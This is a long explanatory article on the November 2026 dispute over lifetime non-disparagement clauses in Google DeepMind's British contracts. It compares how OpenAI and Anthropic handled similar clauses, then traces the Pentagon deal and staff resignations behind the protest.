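# Google's response to DeepMind staff over non-disparagement clauses and AI risk warnings, November 2026

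## Non-disparagement clauses and Google DeepMind

In early November 2026, staff in Google DeepMind's British offices were pressing Google to remove a contract term that bars them for life from criticising the company. The Washington Post made the dispute public on 3 November after examining one contract and interviewing two employees, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). The employees said the term could stop researchers from warning the public about the artificial intelligence (AI) they build. Google answered that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and had already removed the post-employment part from new hires' contracts. It did not change existing contracts, including those of the protesting staff, as IBTimes UK reported in *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

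Almost everything publicly known about the clause comes from that one newspaper report. Radar Digital paraphrases the clause without quoting it. What such a clause covers depends on its exact wording, so a lawyer could explain how clauses of this type usually work, but not exactly what this one covers.

### What each clause forbids

A non-disparagement clause is a contract term that bars a person from criticising a company, even if what they say is true and not secret. It therefore reaches further than defamation law. In England, someone sued for defamation can win by proving that the statement was true. Someone who has promised not to criticise a company cannot rely on truth in the same way, because the company is suing over the broken promise. The company can ask a court for money or for an order to stop the criticism, though a letter from its lawyers is often enough to stop it.

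The same contracts also contain confidentiality clauses and non-competes. A confidentiality clause bars employees from revealing secret information, whether or not it is critical of the company. A non-compete bars them from working for a rival for some time after they leave.

Suppose a former researcher posts: "The lab spent two days testing its new model for dangerous behaviour, and that was reckless." If the lab has never published the length of its tests, the confidentiality clause covers "two days". The non-disparagement clause covers "reckless", which is criticism but reveals no secret. A broadly worded non-disparagement clause might also cover "two days", since readers will think less of the lab for it. The non-compete would matter only if the researcher took a job at another lab.

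If the lab publishes its testing schedule, "two days" is no longer secret, so only the non-disparagement clause applies. If the schedule is still secret but the researcher says two days was ample, only the confidentiality clause applies, because the statement is praise.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from DeepMind in October 2026 over Google's military contracts. In her resignation letter, which Biddle (2026) quotes in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, she wrote, "I no longer believe that our technology will have a net positive impact". This is an opinion about an employer's products and reveals no secret, but a ban on criticism, read literally, would cover it once she made it public.

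Some coverage calls the DeepMind clause an "NDA" (non-disclosure agreement), which is another name for a confidentiality clause. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* uses that label in its headline and text, but also correctly describes the clause as a non-disparagement agreement. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, uses the correct name but defines it as a way to stop workers disclosing information that the company considers negative, which conflates criticism with disclosure.

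The mix-up makes the staff's demand look larger than it is. A reader of either article could wrongly conclude that removing the clause would let DeepMind researchers publish what they know. DeepMind's contracts almost certainly contain a confidentiality clause as well, and English law protects an employer's trade secrets after a job ends even if the contract doesn't mention them. Deleting the non-disparagement clause would free the researcher in the example to write "reckless" but not "two days".

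An innocent explanation for the loose usage is that companies sometimes put both restrictions into one document, which people then call an NDA. In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper described such an agreement at OpenAI, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. It contained nondisclosure and non-disparagement provisions, barred departing staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and made it a breach for a former employee even to acknowledge that the agreement existed.

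### For the length of the job, or for life

A non-disparagement clause can include a post-employment restriction, which still binds a person after they leave. This part of the clause probably has the most effect, because current employees who attack the company in the newspapers already risk dismissal without it. The company cannot dismiss someone who has left, so if their statement is neither false nor confidential, the contract may be its only means of restraining them.

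The "lifetime" duty in the contract that the Post examined continued after an employee left and had no end date, according to *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), an article from the Polish technology site Spider's Web. On paper, a researcher who left at thirty would still be bound by it at seventy.

DeepMind's non-competes are mild by comparison, at least in length. Some of its British staff may not join a competitor for up to a year after leaving, but the company keeps paying their salary during that time, according to heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*, which cites Business Insider. The period depends on how long the person worked there and how important they are to the company. Google has defended these terms as standard, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete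 Rules* (2025). Each extra month costs the employer another month's pay, which discourages long terms in a way that an unpaid promise of silence with no end date does not.

### An assurance and a release

Radar Digital reports that a Google executive told employees the company does not apply the restriction to people who have left. Such a statement is a non-enforcement assurance, which leaves the clause in the signed contract. A release, by contrast, is a binding written act by which a company frees someone from a clause already signed. Spider's Web points out that an employer saying it does not intend to use a provision is different from removing it.

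Someone with a release can produce the document if the company's lawyers write to them, but someone with only an assurance has to hope that the company still stands by it, that it covers their case, and that a court would hold the company to it if the company changed its mind. Courts sometimes do hold parties to such statements, but few people would want to pay for a court case to find out. An assurance about what a company does now also leaves open what it will do in ten years, when a lifetime clause would still apply.

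Releases also have a practical weakness, since they have to reach people. After Piper's reporting, OpenAI emailed some former employees to free them from their non-disparagement obligations. The post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* observed that few had publicly confirmed being released, and inferred that the emails had probably not gone to everyone. Because the agreement was secret, an outsider could not tell whether a silent former employee was free, bound or uninterested. Current employees have a simpler route, since they and the company can agree to amend the contract. DeepMind's current staff want roughly this, and are asking Google to apply the change it made for new hires to the older agreements.

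### Google DeepMind and its British contracts

"Google DeepMind" is a trading name, so it is not obvious which company would have to sign those amendments. The company behind the name is DeepMind Technologies Limited. *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)*, its entry at Companies House, the British company register, lists it as a private company incorporated on 23 September 2010 with a registered office in London. Google bought it in 2014 and later merged it with Google Brain, an in-house AI research team. The Wikipedia article *Google DeepMind* lists the laboratory as a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company, with about 6,000 employees in 2025.

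Yet the British company does not seem to employ its own workforce. Its accounts state that other Alphabet companies employ the staff directly and pass on the cost, which was £1.01 billion in 2024, according to the forecasting firm FutureSearch. If that is also true of the contracts in dispute, another Alphabet company has the power to amend them, though in practice the decision is Google's either way.

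DeepMind's leadership changed in August 2026, three months before the protest became public. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and had run it since, gave up day-to-day charge to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then its chief technology officer, took over the laboratory and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced the change in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a pair of messages to staff. Kavukcuoglu had moved to Mountain View, California, within the previous year, and *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) describes the reshuffle as a transfer of power away from London. The reshuffle also shows that the executives behind an informal assurance can change quickly while the contracts remain in place.

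DeepMind is still headquartered in London, where Hassabis works from its new offices. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) puts the London workforce at 1,200. A union campaign among British staff would cover roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), citing WIRED. Radar Digital notes that nobody has disclosed how many people are under the lifetime clause.

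People who work in London normally have employment contracts governed by British law. California, Google's home state, does not enforce most non-competes, but in Britain they are common, and legal if the company states which business interests it is protecting, according to Futurism's *Salad Days*. British law also shields protected disclosures, which are reports of wrongdoing or danger that meet certain legal tests. No contract can bar them, but a lot of ordinary criticism would not meet those tests.

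### The case for and against such clauses

The case against silencing AI staff starts with how little outsiders can see. Anyone can try a model once a company has released it, but only insiders know how long the company tested it, which results worried people, and who objected. Wilkins relays an anonymous DeepMind employee's remark to the Post about disclosures by staff: "often this is the only way that people find out about the harms". The employee has a stake in the dispute, and "only" is a bit strong, because laboratories publish safety reports and outside testers examine some models before release. But a company chooses what goes into its own reports, and staff are among the few people who can tell what it left out.

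The essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* is an example of what the public can learn this way but would be unlikely to learn from a company's own announcement of a contract. Its author, a former researcher, recounts drafting a 25-page proposal of contract language and oversight mechanisms for Google's dealings with the Pentagon. The author sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, but nothing came of it. The author writes that senior management had insisted Google would not sign a deal, and that Google then signed one without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance by AI.

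The demand for a right to warn is based on arguments like these. Such a right would let AI company staff tell the public about risks without breaching a contract or suffering retaliation. Current and former employees of several laboratories made that demand in a 2024 open letter.

A non-disparagement clause can keep people quiet even if no court would uphold it, because they fear it anyway. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. The A.V. Club repeats another remark made to the Post: "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." This is weak as a claim about Google's motives, because companies copy old contract terms forward for years without anybody thinking about them, and outsiders could not tell a forgotten clause from a deliberate one. The chilling effect does not depend on the motive, since a researcher who cannot afford a lawsuit against Google will be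 careful in either case.

Protecting trade secrets, the most obvious reason employers have for non-disparagement clauses, is a good reason for a confidentiality clause but does little to justify a separate ban on criticism. A confidentiality clause already covers criticism that reveals a secret, so the separate ban only adds restrictions on criticism that reveals none.

Protecting a company's reputation is a better argument for these clauses. Spider's Web remarks that criticising an employer does not make an employee an impartial judge, because the employee may misjudge a risk, lack the wider business context, or simply disagree with the company's direction. Former insiders also speak with an authority that the public cannot easily check, and a company may be unable to rebut them without disclosing internal records. Google could hardly answer the essay about the Pentagon deal in detail without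 describing the negotiations. But defamation law already gives a company a remedy against damaging falsehoods. A non-disparagement clause mostly adds power over true statements and honest opinions, which the public has most reason to want in a dispute about safety.

A company may also want to keep disagreements internal. People may speak more frankly in meetings if they do not expect a colleague to denounce them in public afterward, and Google says it encourages open discussion of safety and provides internal channels for concerns. This is a fair reason to ask current employees for restraint. It is a weaker reason to restrict former employees, who can no longer use those channels, and it is hard to see how it could justify a lifetime restriction.

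Many DeepMind staff had to accept their non-disparagement clause as a condition of being hired, Wilkins reports. They gave up the right to criticise decisions Google had not yet made, in many cases about systems that did not yet exist. Companies also often pay for silence when they settle a dispute, but the other party then knows what the dispute was about and can decide how much money to ask for.

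## How OpenAI and Anthropic dealt with similar clauses

DeepMind's staff accepted their non-disparagement clause when they joined, while OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked people for a similar lifetime promise when they left. In May 2024, OpenAI had to decide what to do about the promises it already held, perhaps more than 500 of them. Anthropic, a rival laboratory founded by former OpenAI employees, faced a similar problem on a smaller scale that summer. Both companies took steps to help people who had already signed and changed the paperwork for everyone else.

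### OpenAI's exit agreement

People leaving OpenAI received a general release, a document in which they gave up legal claims against the company. It also contained a non-disparagement clause, which *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reproduces. Signers promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". They also promised to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever", and accepted liability for "all damages OpenAI might incur" if they broke it.

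How far this reached is arguable, since a careful warning about a model is not obviously "calculated" to harm anyone's reputation. One former employee who signed commented on the same post that it had seemed absurd to think OpenAI could sue people for saying true and reasonable things. After taking legal advice, this person came to think the whole agreement was probably unenforceable.

Most people probably signed because of the money at stake. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that they earned gradually. Once earned, or "vested", equity is normally theirs to keep. But anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all of it, according to the passage of Kelsey Piper's report that Willison reproduced. A separation letter required holders of vested units to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units", according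 to Piper's follow-up in Vox, as quoted by the blogger Hasnain. Piper also reported that OpenAI gave some people only seven days.

The threat to equity applied only to some leavers. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, and someone who worked there in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, recalls having no equity to lose. For later leavers, though, the terms were harsher than DeepMind's, because they stood to lose pay for work they had already done. A recruit who dislikes DeepMind's clause can turn down the job and lose only the offer.

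### May 2024

The secrecy term kept the arrangement hidden until Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring, refused to sign the agreement and so never promised to conceal it. Piper published the story on 17 May.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the post.

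Four days later Vox published documents that made this harder to believe. Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that threatened former employees' equity, Gizmodo reported. Kwon, who had signed the separation letter with the 60-day deadline, told staff that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier and said, "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me." The signatures show that the executives approved the documents, but not that they read every clause. In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, stated in a court filing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about what he knew, according to Fortune (2025). Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and the filing was part of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

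Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported that Altman and several other executives took questions from staff about the contract on 22 May. The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that, whether or not they had signed, it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI also said in a public statement that it would remove the non-disparagement language from its exit paperwork and release former employees from existing clauses, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

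Under a mutual clause, each side promises not to criticise the other. OpenAI's exception for these clauses was understandable, because if it had released people from their promises, it would still have been bound by its own unless they agreed to release it. But people with enough bargaining power to get a mutual clause tend to be senior, so the exception probably kept some of the best-informed former insiders quiet.

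### What the emails did

OpenAI's wording varied between recipients. One quoted an email saying that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Another, who had left before the equity provision existed, quoted one saying that OpenAI "is releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision". (A non-solicitation provision bars a person from luring away the company's staff or customers.) The first email is an assurance that OpenAI won't enforce the agreement, while the second at least reads like a release from those provisions.

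Even the second may not have been binding. The former employee who had taken legal advice received a similar email and pointed out that, under the original agreement, any change had to be in writing and signed by both parties. Nobody had signed anything new. OpenAI would have looked foolish suing someone it had just sent such an email, so the defect probably made little difference for everyday criticism. It might matter more to someone whose criticism lost OpenAI a large contract.

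The release lifted the ban on criticism but not the promise to keep the agreement secret, so a recipient who announced the release would reveal that the agreement had existed. The person who noticed this said nothing in public, wrote to OpenAI's human resources department for permission to mention the old agreement, and got it.

By the end of May 2024, only five people had publicly reported a release, and this trap may explain why some others stayed silent. One participant in the online discussion had been in touch with about half a dozen former employees, all of whom later said OpenAI had released them. OpenAI therefore probably sent the emails to more people than the public count suggested.

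Former employees who still held equity had another reason for caution. Because OpenAI was a private company, they could sell their stakes only in occasional sales that it arranged. Piper had reported that when people objected to losing their equity, OpenAI threatened to exclude them from those sales instead. Its promise not to cancel vested units did not rule out such exclusion.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

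The same former employee who had taken legal advice thought three things did more than non-disparagement clauses to keep researchers quiet: confidentiality agreements, the laboratories' informal power to make life harder for a critic's colleagues or collaborators, and researchers' wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. All three remain after a company deletes its ban on criticism.

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's emails, thirteen current and former laboratory employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

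1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide an anonymous way for current and former employees to raise such concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let these people raise concerns in public too, provided they protect trade secrets.
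4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first principle would remove most of what DeepMind's staff object to, but a complaint about a military contract, like Liguori's, might not count as "risk-related". The fourth is a much bigger demand, because whoever leaked information would have to judge whether the other routes had failed, and a careless leak could expose a security flaw or a dangerous technique. The signatories tried to limit this risk by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed.

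Eleven of the signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two, Neel Nanda and Ramana Kumar, came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Nanda was at DeepMind at the time and had previously worked at Anthropic, while Kumar had left DeepMind. Six of the OpenAI signatories withheld their names. Platformer complained that the group accused OpenAI of recklessness without giving many details. Confidentiality agreements would partly explain that, but it left readers with little to judge.

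OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, but it did not address the four principles. Google declined to comment.

### Anthropic's statement of July 2024

About a month later, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, citing private information, wrote that Anthropic had offered at least one employee money to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had "historically included standard non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements" and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Severance agreements usually offer extra money to dismissed employees. McCandlish added that Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity and had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June.

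The employment contracts outside the United States are the closest known parallel to DeepMind's British ones, because in both cases the restriction was a condition of employment. McCandlish did not say which countries they covered or how many people had signed them.

McCandlish told people who had already signed that they could say so publicly, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreement against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. This was narrower than OpenAI's release, which was not limited by subject. A reader asked whether Anthropic would still enforce the clauses on other subjects, and pointed out that this would be strange for a company that had just said that using them routinely conflicted with its mission.

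McCandlish had also written that some earlier agreements were "unclear" about whether signers could disclose them. A former employee replied that theirs had explicitly forbidden it. McCandlish then clarified that everyone was free to say they had signed, even if an earlier agreement prohibited it. He added that Anthropic would continue to honour mutual agreements and that anyone with concerns should email human resources. The former employee later said Anthropic had released them from the entire agreement.

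At least one person who objected publicly got a full release. Others could ask for one, but asking would suggest to Anthropic that they might want to criticise it, so a cautious person may choose not to ask.

### The written policies in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has since added a commitment on such clauses to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its public policy for managing severe risks from its models. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, commits the company not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage employees, candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Any non-disparagement clause it does offer must leave people free to raise those concerns and to disclose that the clause exists.

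Anthropic can therefore still ask people not to criticise it on other subjects, and a former employee would have to guess whether a particular complaint counts as a safety complaint. The commitment is also easier to change than a contract, because Anthropic's board can approve a new version without asking the people the commitment protects. The company must publish any changes by the day they take effect, and it lists four new versions between February and May 2026.

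Anthropic was slower to publish its rules for reporting concerns inside the company. It had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), but said it planned to share more soon. The policy it then published covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) pointed out that Anthropic deals with other misconduct under policies it had not made public. Under the July 2026 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, staff can report breaches anonymously and choose between recipients, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation.

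In July 2024, insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements appeared to make staff seek permission before going to regulators. That October, OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* questioned how much of the policy was public relations. In the current version, dated 12 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) promises not to retaliate against people who raise concerns in good faith, including concerns that its models could harm society. Staff may go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company first.

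OpenAI discusses disclosure to the public only in its policy's appendix for the European Union, where it notes that the law may protect such disclosure in limited circumstances, for example if an earlier report led to no action or if the danger is imminent. The appendix has no entry for Britain. OpenAI says it leaves out countries whose law adds nothing or does not apply to the company, so Britain's omission is surprising, given its law on protected disclosures. Outside the EU appendix, the policy's definition of OpenAI's personnel also omits former employees, who were at the centre of the 2024 dispute. When announcing the policy, OpenAI (2026) stated that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures.

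A dispute in autumn 2026 shows how much can depend on that last restriction. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang alleged that OpenAI had fired them on pretexts, as punishment for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI broke its promise against retaliation if their account is right, but the promise did not cover what they did if OpenAI's account is right. Outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right, because the evidence probably includes the information that OpenAI considers sensitive.

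Google DeepMind had published no whistleblowing policy at all when AIWI compared the leading companies.

### How to compare remedies

How thoroughly a company frees people from a non-disparagement clause depends mainly on whether the remedy covers contracts already signed, whether it is in writing, whether the company sends it to each person, and what exceptions it makes.

| | OpenAI's release, May 2024 | Anthropic's statement, July 2024 | Anthropic's policy, July 2026 |
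|---|---|---|---|
| Old contracts | Covers them | Covers them | Promises not to "impose" such clauses; does not expressly cancel old ones |
| In writing | Yes, in emails with differing wording | Yes, in forum comments | Yes, in a policy that the company can revise |
| Sent to each person | Sent to many individually; total unknown | No; people could email human resources | No |
| Exceptions | Mutual clauses | Mutual agreements; the promise not to enforce covers only safety concerns | Clauses may still restrict criticism unrelated to safety |

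Coverage of old contracts matters most to people who have already signed, since a better template helps only new recruits. An individual letter gives people written proof without requiring them to follow a forum or identify themselves as possible critics. Exceptions are easiest to deal with when they are narrow and clear. Someone with a mutual clause at least knows that OpenAI's exception applies to them, but someone relying on Anthropic's promise about safety has to predict, before criticizing the company, how it would classify the criticism.

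## How the DeepMind staff protest arose, 2025 to October 2026

OpenAI's non-disparagement clause became public because a researcher refused to sign it. DeepMind's staff had already signed theirs, and many seem to have forgotten it or never noticed it. They reread their contracts in October 2026, after their colleague Sofia Liguori publicly criticised Google despite her own clause. Her dispute with Google was over military contracts, which had divided staff since the company rewrote its ethical rules for AI early in 2025.

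### New principles and old contracts

DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014 on the condition, according to Hassabis, that nobody would use its technology for "military or intelligence purposes". In 2018 DeepMind publicly pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person deciding each time. Google's first AI principles, published the same year, ruled out AI for weapons designed mainly to injure people and for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new principles that dropped both prohibitions. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, gives this history in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner, 2026).

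Google justified the change by citing global competition in AI and the need for companies and governments to cooperate on national security, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The new principles still call for human oversight, testing, and respect for international law and human rights. Hassabis said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles", which is hard to reconcile with the removal of the two prohibitions.

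Google now apparently asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Turner objects that a principle should commit a company in advance, so that it cannot talk itself out of it later. A balancing test has the advantage of allowing a defensive system that a flat ban might rule out, but it is harder for employees to check. They could tell from a news report whether a new contract broke a flat ban. To check a balancing test, they would need to know what the contract says and how management weighed it, so most staff would have to take management's word that the project passed.

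One engineer protested Google's work for the Israeli government by handing out flyers in DeepMind's London offices. He also emailed colleagues about the dropped promises and urged them to join a union. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he later brought a legal claim for unfair dismissal, arguing that he had acted as a whistleblower. He says Google treated him as having resigned when he had not. Google DeepMind disputes his account.

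In April 2025 a different complaint about DeepMind's British contracts reached the press. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote on X that employees contacted him every week "in despair" about their notice periods and non-competes. He advised people not to sign such terms and called them an abuse of power. Jacobs's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing* reported that staff working on Google's Gemini models often faced six-month non-competes, while senior researchers could face a full year. Google replied that it used non-competes selectively. De Freitas had an interest in the matter because he recruits from the same pool of researchers, but former DeepMind employees also complained to Business Insider.

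None of this coverage seems to have drawn attention to the non-disparagement clause. The clause affects only people who want to criticise the company, while a non-compete affects almost everyone who leaves for a rival, as soon as they try to start the new job. In early 2025, few former DeepMind employees were criticising the company publicly.

### The Pentagon agreement of April 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to supply their models for "all lawful use". Turner warned colleagues that this phrase could cover autonomous weapons and mass analysis of personal data. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on both, and the government labelled it a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with other customers. OpenAI reached an agreement and said it had kept similar restrictions, but some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording.

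More than 600 Google employees, including Liguori, signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work. Google signed a classified agreement on 27 April, hours after the letter became public, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Turner learned of the agreement at 11:45 that night through a Signal group. He says Google never announced it internally.

According to a summary of the employees' letter in Value the Markets' *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*, they argued that classified work removes Google's only reliable way to prevent misuse of its AI. A company that runs a model on its own servers can usually monitor customers and cut off those who break its rules. This is much harder on a classified network. Google's products for customers with these networks include an "air-gapped" appliance, which has no connection to outside networks. Even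 a strict contract would be hard to enforce if Google could not see what the customer was doing.

Accounts differ on how strict Google's contract is. According to EconoTimes, The Information reported that the contract permits any lawful government purpose, while the BBC reported that it limits domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons and requires appropriate human oversight. Turner says the limits are not binding, because the contract states only what the AI "should not" do. These accounts are compatible if the limits are statements of intent and the permission is an enforceable right. The full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check this.

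Google defended the agreement the next day but had not published a statement about it when Value the Markets published its article. It later told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles and acceptable-use policies, and that employees have channels for raising concerns.

By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures, a DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2026). In 2018 thousands of employees had signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. Someone who spoke to Fortune thought Google had learned from that defeat, and said it had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for employees to organise. The smaller number of signatures in 2026 may therefore reflect how hard it was to reach people as well as how many objected.

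British staff began a union campaign, which Nolan (2026) links to the Pentagon deal in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. Mayrhofer, a Google security leader, resigned and complained that top management made such decisions without any internal debate, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026).

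### Alex Turner's account

Turner left DeepMind on 9 June and published *Why I left Google DeepMind* on 15 July. Most public accounts of the dispute describe petitions and resignations, but Turner's also describes months of trying to change the decision through people who might have had the power to change it.

Turner began in January with Google's sales of cloud services to American immigration agencies. When the Pentagon dispute broke out in late February, he posted in DeepMind's discussion channel that Google should stand with Anthropic. More than 125 colleagues reacted to the post with hearts. He understood that Google discouraged organising through large internal channels, so he wrote privately to people who had reacted and asked them to sign a petition. About 250 people signed within a day or two.

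The petition was addressed to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, who had signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons. Turner hoped Dean would threaten to leave. In March Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. He also had lunch with Turner that month, and Turner brought the 25-page proposal that he later sent to Hassabis.

That proposal would have ruled out AI targeting without human control and untargeted profiling of people, while allowing uses such as missile defence. A seven-member review body, with two seats for Google's cloud business, would have advised on contracts and could have delayed a deal by up to ten days. Management could have overruled it, but a yearly report to AI staff would have disclosed any such decision. Turner included some provisions he expected to give up in negotiation. Experts in military and surveillance law suggested improvements.

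Dean did not take up the idea of leading the review body. Hassabis answered Turner's message of 1 April by asking him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. One of them referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said a response would take months. Turner contacted the senior staff again and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, but got no reply. Google signed before the end of April.

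Turner lost the argument, and his account leaves gaps. He does not disclose what Dean said at lunch. He accepts that the policy staff may have had a legitimate reason for not answering, and that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. He also notes that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, so its internal checks sometimes work. His evidence better supports the narrower claim that a well-connected employee with a detailed proposal could reach the head of the laboratory and still not get an evaluation before the decision.

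Hassabis has defended his approach as a way to build trust and keep a seat "at the table" when safety decisions arise. He had earlier tried to give DeepMind a more independent legal structure, but Pichai refused. Turner draws the opposite lesson from that history and wants binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation.

Turner published all this without any known legal threat from Google. But he was based in San Francisco, so he may never have signed the clause in the British contracts, and his example would have given a colleague in London only limited reassurance.

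### Departures in August and September

In August, Google moved its AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind into global affairs, a department that deals with public policy and governments. Critics feared that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. A team outside the laboratory could in principle be more independent of the people building the models, but it would rely on them to show it their work and would answer to a department with its own interest in good relations with governments.

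The move came in the same month that DeepMind's leadership changed. Dean also left Google. Turner welcomed his departure as consistent with the 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public information linked it to the Pentagon deal. Some DeepMind employees saw the leadership changes as further weakening a unit that had once been independent, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

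In September two more DeepMind researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, resigned over the dangers of AI. Chughtai warned that AI might be advancing faster than alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Engels said advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years, according to *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026). Their resignations were part of a wider run of departures from AI laboratories that autumn. Liguori resigned a month later for a different reason.

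### Why Sofia Liguori resigned

Liguori joined DeepMind in May 2023 with a background in theoretical physics and in training AI to play video games. She worked in London on a team that looked for socially useful applications of AI. Her project aimed to cut carbon emissions by routing electricity through the power grid more efficiently. She later described such work to Breese as "building the nice face of the devil" (*The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, 2026).

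Liguori says that when she joined, she knew nothing about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract signed in 2021 under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israeli public bodies. It bars the companies from shutting off their services or denying them to particular government bodies. Google has said the work is not aimed at sensitive or classified military tasks involving weapons or intelligence, but training materials leaked in 2022 indicated that Israel's defence ministry could use Google's tools for detecting faces and tracking objects. Liguori learned more about the contract while on maternity leave during the war in Gaza, and came to regard her employer as complicit in genocide.

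Shortly after returning to work in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues to ask how a team devoted to "AI for good" could avoid even discussing Nimbus. A senior manager refused her request to raise it at a team meeting. She then began posting news articles in internal channels, and says the company deleted links containing the word "genocide" because its policies prohibited "aggressive language". Applying such a rule to headlines would make much of the reporting on the subject difficult to share, although companies commonly moderate internal discussion and the word is bitterly contested.

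The Pentagon agreement finally led Liguori to leave. She stopped working the day after it became public, using sick leave and holiday, and never went back. She told Breese she had tried to change the company from inside but had "reached a level of disgust" that made staying impossible. Her last day was 20 October 2026.

In her resignation letter she urged colleagues to "stay human" in the face of military work. She could imagine a world in which AI helped to decarbonise power grids and protect ecosystems, but wrote that "it's not this world". She called the race to deploy agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) a "terrible idea" in present conditions. Her objections went beyond Google's military customers, but she left because of them, telling Biddle that she could no longer work for a company that was going to help kill people.

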